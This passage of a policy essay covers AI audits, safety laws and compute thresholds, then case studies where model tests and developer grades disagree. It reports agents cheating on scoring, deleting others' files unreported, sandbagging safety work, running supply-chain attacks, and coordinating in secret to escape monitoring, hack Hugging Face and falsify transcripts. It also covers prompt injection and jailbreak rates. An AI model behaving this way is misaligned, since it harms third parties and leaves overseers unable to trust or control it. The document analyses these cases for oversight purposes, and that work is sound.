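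Permanent evaluators inside the company could shorten the delay, because they would not have to get to know the company afresh for each audit. Anthropic expects them to observe models during training and follow decisions about how to release those models. The arrangement began too recently to show whether they will publish faster. They may also come to see the company as their colleagues there do, which is a reason to replace them periodically.

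The shortage of qualified people may be the hardest problem. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, on a question that may affect the whole industry. In late 2025, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main research areas for the following year, far less than the $1 billion each that Anthropic and Accenture later promised. But money can expand the workforce faster than it can improve the methods. Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while doubts remain about the field's science and independence. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report it.

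Brundage and colleagues would let small specialist groups combine into teams, accredit auditors in particular subjects, and protect careful researchers from legal threats. They also want a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one the United States created for company auditors after the Enron scandal. Nobody has tried most of this for AI, so there is no evidence yet that it works.

Some of the remedies also conflict. When METR was short of staff in 2025, it hired a senior economist whose previous job was at OpenAI. A long waiting period would have made METR look more independent but left it without him for months. Many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have worked for a developer, so strict independence rules would shrink an already small pool. Until more auditors are available, it would be more realistic to let these people immediately audit companies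 other than their former employer, and to publish where they used to work.

None of these remedies would force a reluctant developer to let auditors in, and only a legal duty to admit them could. METR's 2026 assessments with companies all depended on an invitation, so they provide little evidence about the developers that declined to take part.

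## What laws and standards require assessors to check

A law on AI has to settle which property of a model or company triggers a duty and what somebody must then examine. The trigger need not resemble the thing examined. California's main AI safety law, for instance, applies to companies that train a sufficiently large model, but much of what they must publish concerns their own management.

Most of these laws measure a model's size by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. The usual American threshold is 10^26 operations, and the European one is 10^25.

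| Rule | Trigger | What somebody examines | Who checks | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | High-impact abilities, presumed above 10^25 operations | The model's test results, risks, security and serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | A summary of the training content | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
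| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | The developer signs | A company framework and a report on each model | The AI Office, often after outside evaluators | Summaries, where these help to limit risk | None of its own |
| California's SB 53 | A model above 10^26 operations, with extra duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Whether the company follows its own framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The Attorney General, who can sue | The framework and the model reports | Up to $1 million per violation |
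| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | A state office for AI developers | The framework and the model reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A large frontier developer | The developer | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | The framework | Civil penalties |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation applies | Its system for managing AI | A certification body | The certificate | Loss of the certificate |

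### Europe: tests of the model and a framework for the company

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring a model assessment. Every developer of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training content. If the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, the developer must also test it with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

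The Act presumes that a model has high-impact abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that a model can also qualify without reaching that number. The Commission can designate one after considering its benchmark scores, its training data or how many people use it.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter requires a framework for the whole company and a separate report on each model before release. Developers must also generally bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified. Meta refused to sign the Code, so it has to show compliance in some other way. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to do the same for the duties that chapter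 doesn't cover.

An assessor who has both the company's framework and the report on a model can check whether the report applies the risk limits set in the framework. The AI Office receives both documents, but the public may get only summaries, so a hospital usually could not make that comparison itself.

### The American states: a company's own promises

SB 53 applies to developers based on the models they train, but most of its requirements concern the company rather than the model. It covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A developer that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year must write, publish and follow a framework explaining how it sets danger thresholds, applies safeguards, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from its internal use of models. It must also send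 the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use, but the public does not see these summaries.

Each time a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report. The report must summarise the developer's risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved, though the developer does not have to use any.

The law lets each company set its own thresholds, so compliance consists largely of keeping promises that the company wrote. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex therefore centred on the wording of OpenAI's framework. A company can still weaken its promises, but this is harder to do quietly because it must publish any materially changed framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

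*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, defends this division of work. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence. Government bodies then verify their claims. The report treats the law as a way to gather evidence for better rules later. This is a reasonable defence of a first law, though it depends on the state being able to verify much of what companies claim. Some people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic or OpenAI, and Ball, who served on its advisory group, is now at OpenAI.

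*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Only Illinois requires an annual independent audit. Since developers replace their models more often than once a year, the audit should be more useful for judging how a company makes decisions than for judging any model on sale.

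### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the management system

Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary, and the organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate will cover. An auditor checks whether the organisation assigns responsibility for AI, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects problems. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year.

As with TÜV Rheinland's audit of PIP, none of this shows whether the product is sound. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025 and has since replaced its models several times. A hospital that is shown such a certificate should ask for its scope, because a company could certify its customer service software and leave out the model the hospital wants to buy.

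### What is in force, and what enforcement shows

The EU duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market before that date. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026, so there has been little time to build an enforcement record. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later.

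In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, though nobody was hurt. California officials said the attack did not reach SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law's definition of a critical safety incident helps to explain why. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or is injured. If a model deceives its developer to escape its controls, that counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

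So a law can cover a company without requiring it to report a given event, because the reporting duty applies only under its own conditions. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed Wiener's earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. OpenAI has asked the state to widen the reporting duty.

California is trying to provide the outside assessors that SB 53 lacks. In September 2026 it enacted SB 813, which sets up a framework for certifying independent organisations that assess models and systems for risk, and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law by itself requires developers to be audited. De Boer notes in *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* that the registry does not have to be fully running until 1 January 2029.

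The recommendations in a state report published in November go much further. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and use. It also recommends that the state be able to order a dangerous model shut down and cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. If it did, assessors would for the first time check Californian developers against the state's standards instead of the developers' own.

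### Why training compute is a poor trigger

Ball and Ramakrishnan began their case against compute triggers with OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, the month SB 1047 was vetoed. The bill would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Much of o1's ability came from reinforcement learning and extra computing time for each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at programming and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan thought it almost certainly fell below the threshold. The threshold was a rough way to pick out the generation of models after GPT-4, and they saw no research showing that models become especially dangerous at that level.

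Compute is also hard to count. Suppose one model writes the practice questions used to train another, or a training run crashes and has to restart from an earlier point. Each rule has to specify whether that compute counts, and a developer close to the threshold has a reason to prefer excluding it. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected states to decide this differently, so the same model might be covered in one state and exempt in another.

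SB 53 settles part of this. It counts the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, but does not mention generating synthetic data (training material that a model produces). The Commission's guidelines on the EU Act count synthetic data too. A hypothetical model shows how much this difference can matter.

| Work done | Operations | California | EU |
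|---|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^25 | Not mentioned | Counts |
| **Total** | **11 × 10^25** | **9 × 10^25, or 11 × 10^25 with synthetic data** | **11 × 10^25** |

The model is exempt in California under the narrower reading and covered under the wider one. In Europe it is far above the threshold under either reading.

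### What Anthropic's figures imply

Until December 2026, outsiders could only guess how many current models passed 10^26 training operations. Then Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high.

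The figure would be less striking if it left out reinforcement learning, which California counts. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic clarified that the figure includes this later training and said that many models used "considerably less" than 10^26. Replying to that post, Vladimir Nesov notes that the statement covers most models, not all, and guesses that Mythos and Fable used more, and probably Opus 5.5 too.

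The effect of the threshold under SB 53 depends on the duty. A Claude model below the threshold is not a frontier model as the law defines the term, so SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a report when releasing it or to report an accident involving it, however serious. Anthropic publishes system cards for such models anyway, but SB 53 would allow it to stop.

The company probably remains covered, because one qualifying model is enough, even one it never releases. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, which suggests it considers itself covered. But the law's framework duty applies to the company's frontier models, so the part the state can enforce could exclude most of the products customers use.

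A developer that trains its models more efficiently might not be covered at all. The revenue test applies only to companies that have already met the compute test, so a company with $50 billion in revenue and no model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have no obligations under SB 53. New York's law has the same weakness because it follows California's definition.

Europe's rule holds up better. Its threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations, and the Commission could still designate a model below it for its abilities. That margin will shrink, though. If the compute needed to reach the same level of ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2026, just above the EU threshold.

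backslashN draws a wider conclusion, that the figures are bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If a frontier model needs less compute than experts thought, more unmonitored clusters could train one. This seems right as far as it goes, but how much it matters depends on whether others can learn the methods that made Anthropic's training efficient.

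### Spending, abilities or both

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the compute test with one based on spending. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect this threshold to need fewer updates, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. It would also be easier to follow for legislators without technical training.

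A spending test would almost certainly apply to Anthropic however little compute each Claude model used. But it has its own counting problems, because a company such as Google would have to decide how much of its spending on chips, data centres and general research belongs to advanced AI. The sample definition also covers work aimed at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", a phrase whose meaning lawyers could dispute for years. Accountants have long experience of allocating costs, though, and a company spending $10 billion could not plausibly claim to spend only $1 billion.

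Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that a spending test would miss a dangerous model from a small developer, which is the main reason to keep a model trigger. A compute trigger also has practical advantages over an ability test, which nobody can run until the model exists. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that compute is measurable and that developers can estimate it before training starts, so they know early whether the law will apply.

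Kaplan's disclosure weakens the claim that compute is easy to verify. Anthropic could measure its own compute, but outsiders had been estimating it incorrectly, so a regulator would have to rely on the company's figures or inspect its records.

Legislators have tried to fix the compute trigger in two opposite ways. To avoid missing efficient models, the May 2024 draft of SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough compute that its developer could expect it to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That clause would probably cover most current Claude models. The final version dropped it and, to avoid burdening developers of cheaper models, exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train. SB 53's revenue test resembles this exemption because it can only narrow the group of companies with the fullest duties.

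The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the same choice between regulating relatively harmless models and missing dangerous ones. On present evidence, missing dangerous models looks like the bigger problem for the state laws. Changing the threshold would help less than adding alternative criteria, so that the law could cover any developer that exceeds a compute or spending threshold or whose model shows dangerous abilities in testing. Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for combined triggers, though they prefer to start from the company. The ability test would still give developers some reason not to look for dangerous abilities, but much less if their spending already brought them under the law.

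SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Only the state legislature can make those changes, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold itself.

### Proposals for a federal law

Congress has not passed a comparable law. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that legislation has largely stalled, but that this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027. The White House may still resist.

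In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web described it that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would not have required outside evaluators to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

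The blocking power applied to a single model and would have been hard to use. METR's work shows that outsiders often cannot rule out a serious risk, but failing to rule one out is far from proving that a catastrophe is imminent. Allowing unlicensed evaluators would have eased the shortage of assessors, but without the checks on competence and independence that California is now introducing. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. If those included the states' framework duties, the country could have lost much of its existing developer assessment and gained only a weak power over models. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

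Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a broader outline for a federal law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five elements have different targets.

| Element | Main target |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment requirements | The developer's own account of its models |
| Testing and auditing | Models, through tests, and the developer, through audits |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer's daily work, including unreleased models |
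| Speed limits on AI that improves itself | How the developer uses one model to build the next |
| Pacing the frontier | Training runs, before there is a finished model to test |

The outline is stronger than the leaked bill in one important respect, because it would let the government block risky training as well as a finished model. Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This would give evaluators time to examine the model before it influences the next one, which a test at public release cannot do. Amodei opposes a general pause, and says Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps towards the framework.

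*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes rules to suit itself. Anthropic can afford embedded evaluators more easily than a small rival could. The strength of the objection depends on which developers the rules cover. Rules that apply only to the few largest developers would do little to keep out start-ups, although they might still suit Anthropic better than its large competitors.

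The waiting period also needs a way to tell when one model is "much stronger" than another, and Kaplan's figures show that compute would be a poor measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. Developers would agree on a series of limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Reinforcement learning does not affect pretraining loss, so a developer could stay within the limit while later training made the model much better at hacking or AI research.

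## Cases where the model and the developer get different verdicts

An assessor may reach different verdicts on a model and its developer. On 1 December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes figures for how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The table combines some of these figures with company grades from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index and one decision by the US government. No company got more than a C+ in the index, so "rates well" means only that a developer came in the top three.

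| | Developer rates well | Developer rates badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Model tests well** | GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs; the index gave OpenAI a C | Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs; the Pentagon calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk |
| **Model tests badly** | Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs; the index gave Google DeepMind a C | Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs; the index gave xAI an F |

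Volkswagen would go in the top right because its cars passed their tests while the company cheated. PIP would go in the bottom left because its quality system passed while its implants were fraudulent. Anthropic is on the right only because of the Pentagon's verdict, since the index gave it the best grade of all nine companies. Raters can reach opposite verdicts on a developer when they want different things from it.

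### Cheating rates beside company grades

Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeats every variant five times, according to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

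| Developer | Index score and grade | Cheating rates of its models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Fable 5.2, 4.1%; Opus 5.5, 4.1%; Opus 5, 14.1% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8%; GPT-6.2 Sol, 1.1% |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | Gemini 4 Neon, 8.0%; Gemini 4 Hydrogen, 18.6%; Gemini 3.8 Flash, 62.8% |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | Grok 4.7, 50.9% |

Both sources put xAI well behind the leading models of the other three developers. They differ on which comes first, but the cheating rates are too uncertain to settle the order. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and with 25 scenarios and five repeats, a single cheating run could produce Astra's 0.8%.

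The difference between Google's models is much larger. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, but both get the same C when the grade is for the company. A hospital with thousands of notes a day might well prefer Flash, Google's line of faster, cheaper models. It could not have learned from the grade that Gemini 3.8 Flash was one of the worst models in the test.

Four companies are too few to show whether well-run developers make more honest models. If we take one flagship model from each, the two rankings differ only in that OpenAI and Anthropic swap places. But if cheating were unrelated to the grades, there would still be a one-in-six chance of agreement at least this close (4 of the 24 possible orders). Using Flash to represent Google would move the company from third place to last. The sources also cover different periods, since the institute stopped collecting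 evidence on 3 June and Gray Swan tested models released in November. The index also includes some model benchmarks, so the two kinds of evidence are not fully separate.

A different test can also reverse the ranking. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read. A hospital that wants an agent to sort incoming email might care more about resisting such attacks than about cheating.

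Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers and is building 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it tests. It pays for the public tests itself and has a written conflict-of-interest policy. But it keeps its test questions private, so outsiders cannot check whether the scenarios are fair.

### What a low cheating score can miss

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got very different results when they tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra. In OpenAI's launch test, described above, Astra never exceeded its authority, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol. In a hacking test before Astra's release, AISI found that it attacked targets outside its assignment more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

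Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* that Astra attacked the supply chain, meaning software that other people's programs depend on, in 29.2% of the simulations. It invented identities and added malicious code to imitation open-source projects. AISI had turned off the filters that would normally block such behaviour, so the figure describes the model rather than the product with its filters on.

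One test suggested that Astra behaved much better than Sol, and the other suggested that it behaved worse. Both results could be accurate for the situations they covered. OpenAI may also have improved the model before Gray Swan tested the newer version, but a score of 0.8% on mostly ordinary office and programming tasks would be weak evidence of that.

Tests for cheating can miss other faults. Kovacs (2026) reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* that the model underperformed on safety research, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). An agent that quietly does poor work may never tamper with a scorer or cross a boundary, so it could still get a perfect score for honesty. OpenAI deserves some credit for finding and disclosing the problem, but its monitors had mostly missed it.

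Automated detection also tends to undercount. In a separate study of cheating, AISI used a language model to read the records of each test and treated the cheating rates it found as lower bounds, because the model might have missed some cases.

### OpenAI's unreleased model and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face while taking a hacking test at OpenAI. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* calls this the first publicly verified case of AI models autonomously compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish.

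At first, OpenAI (2026) blamed the attack on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it clarified that the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. This prototype did most of the damage. A certificate that regulators or buyers require at release could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI was never going to apply for one for the prototype.

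Outsiders did have test results for Sol, which played a smaller part. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5.6 system card that, in its tests, Sol could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. That may have been accurate for agents working alone, but in July hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries, and an evaluation that runs each agent separately cannot measure what they can do together.

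OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several missed chances to stop the attack.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent that should have been isolated left a message for others |
| 26 May | An agent gained unauthorised access to the internet |
| Late May | An internal team noticed both kinds of behaviour |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and OpenAI opened a security incident |
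| 8 July | After repairs, agents in a hacking test found a new way to exchange messages |
| 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, so they fixed the immediate fault and let the testing continue.

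OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to find out how much the models could do. Its software monitored models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during the hacking tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too generous, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour.

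OpenAI later found that the instructions and software ChatGPT customers get could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. Someone who tested only the public product could therefore have been right about its safety without knowing what the company was risking internally.

### METR's account

Two METR employees and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Some agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task but took part anyway. OpenAI's report quotes others that refused.

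METR also concluded that the models mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scorer, whereas OpenAI had first said they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Many of the models had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They had found a way to produce the required answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check their method.

The agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated. Auditors rely heavily on such transcripts, so they may need a second record that the model cannot alter.

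METR's report is less helpful for judging OpenAI itself. OpenAI set the period under investigation, which began on 26 June and so left out the warning signs in May. It also excluded its own investigation process and planned fixes from METR's review. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the public account of who missed which warning comes only from OpenAI.

METR studied about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact private information, though METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had affected some decisions about wording and redactions.

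Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September and complained that OpenAI's own report "redacted many important details", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He also said it was reckless of OpenAI not to act more drastically once researchers knew about the agents' behaviour.

### Who could have seen the attack coming

The clearest public warning came from an assessment of developers, METR's Frontier Risk Report, which in May described the risk of small rogue deployments inside OpenAI and three other companies. METR did not predict an attack on an outside company, but it was right to examine the risk inside the developers.

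The frequent cheating that METR found when it tested Sol in June was a partial warning, though OpenAI's openness about the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassured METR. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted a possible complication, which was that Apollo Research had found that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. This could mean that Sol recognised fewer tests or just said so less often.

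The July attack exposed a gap in METR's reasoning. OpenAI's disclosures were evidence that it could detect misbehaviour where its monitors were running, but gave little reason to think that the monitors were running everywhere they should have been, or that a worrying report would reach someone who could stop the work.

The Future of Life Institute's index named OpenAI the leader in risk assessment because of its broad tests and its work with outside testers, yet the accident happened during one of the company's own risk tests. The grade was far less useful than the index's recommendation that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before using models widely inside the company.

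An auditor could have reached a harsher verdict in June by asking for a list of every training run and test in which models could use tools, then checking which ones were monitored. The auditor could also have traced one of the late-May reports to find out who read it. OpenAI has since adopted specific rules that make such checks easier. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

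Other organisations had the same problem as OpenAI. AISI cites incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and one in its own testing. Anthropic has the highest grade in the index and Meta has a D+, so a good grade evidently did not guarantee that a company could contain its models during tests.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 cases in which agents acted against users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to have access to the models and their training data.

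### Extending the law to training

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI asked on 21 August for SB 53 to be extended to cover stronger cybersecurity throughout development and monitoring during training and testing. A monitoring duty would apply during those stages, when a release test is useless. It might have helped in July, because OpenAI already had suitable monitors and would have had to use them.

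People at OpenAI had already noticed warning signs in May, so monitoring alone would not have been enough. The law would also have to specify who must receive an alert and when they must stop the work.

The worry that such rules would favour OpenAI over smaller rivals is similar to OpenAI's own argument a year earlier that large firms can absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". Limiting the new duties to developers with more than $500 million in revenue would largely address this worry, although a smaller company could still have a similar accident.

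### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over how the military could use Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), the company wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and later designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets officials keep a supplier's products out of government systems.

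The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, because a developer that trains and updates a model could change its behaviour, restrict it or withdraw it while soldiers depended on it. This argument does not require evidence that Claude has misbehaved. Even a perfect test result would not refute it, since the company could change the model the next day.

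The argument is reasonable, but it applies to every developer that controls updates to its models. Anthropic differed in that it had openly insisted on limits. That matters to a buyer that will accept none, but it is much weaker evidence that Anthropic would secretly sabotage a product, since a company planning sabotage would have little reason to start a public argument about its terms.

Evidence about Claude's behaviour would have to come from elsewhere. Testers could measure how often it refuses lawful military requests, whether it does worse work on them than on similar civilian ones, and whether an update changes either result. Fable 5.2's cheating rate of 4.1% is some evidence about whether it would be a dependable agent, but almost none about how it would respond to a military order.

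The Future of Life Institute's reviewers made the opposite criticism of Anthropic, citing its "questionable military engagements". The institute reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about the company's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude, it has less control over individual operations than the government's argument might imply, though it still has a great deal of control over what Claude learns in training.

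Courts have ruled differently on two related designations. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

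The first ruling depended on the government's reasons for punishing the company, and the second on the company's power over its product. Neither is a finding that Claude is safe or unsafe. A hospital that reads about the designation should therefore not treat it as a failed safety test, though it might reasonably ask what would happen to its service if it had a dispute with Anthropic over terms of use.

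The government has also acted against particular models. In June, the Commerce Department cited national security in ordering Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol. Better safeguards on a model might resolve this kind of national security objection, but they would not resolve the Pentagon's objection.

Anthropic's stated limits on military use gave the Pentagon the clearest warning of a conflict, and no benchmark could have done the same. The verdict might have been different if the military had run a fixed copy of the weights on its own computers, tested each update and decided when to install it. Anthropic could not then have altered or withdrawn the model in the middle of an operation. The military would still have had to trust what Anthropic had trained into the weights, and the two sides would still have disagreed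 about autonomous weapons and surveillance.

### Testing and restricting Chinese models

Governments have judged Chinese models both by how they perform in tests and by where they come from. In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents based on one of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in the material they were working with. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

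These are serious weaknesses, and a buyer could act on them without knowing anything about the company. However, CAISI is not neutral. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose head presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Other testers can check CAISI's work because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights. METR lists three 2025 evaluations of DeepSeek or Qwen models that it ran without company involvement, using models anyone could download.

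By the time CAISI published its results, several governments had restricted DeepSeek. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked its chatbot service, while Australia, Taiwan and Texas barred it from government devices or agencies. Their main concern was that the service sends users' data to China, where the authorities can demand it from companies. Testing the model's answers could not have revealed this risk, because it depends on the service's privacy policy, the location of its servers and the law that applies to them.

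That concern largely disappears when a hospital runs the published weights on its own computers. A weights file cannot send patient notes to anyone by itself, though an agent with internet access might. In May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate that employees could not use DeepSeek's app, but Microsoft was already offering R1 through its own cloud service. A ban on everything DeepSeek makes would not distinguish between the app and the model.

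The country of origin may still matter for downloaded weights, because a developer or its government could influence the training. In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote insecure code in 19% of cases under ordinary conditions, but in about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accidental effect of political training than a deliberate trap. It found the problem by testing the model, but used its knowledge of the developer's political environment to choose which words to try.

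Country of origin is a poor guide to many other faults. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), four open-weight models from Nvidia and the Chinese developers Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst in Gray Swan's cheating test, cheating in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs. Two closed American models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did even worse. Prompt injection attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded 94.3% of the time. An attack apparently counted as successful if any of 15 attempts worked.

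A company's country doesn't reliably predict its grade either. DeepSeek got an F and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, but the French company Mistral ranked below all three. Alibaba Cloud also did better on benchmarks than the institute's reviewers had expected. A rule against Chinese models would therefore exclude Alibaba Cloud and admit Mistral.

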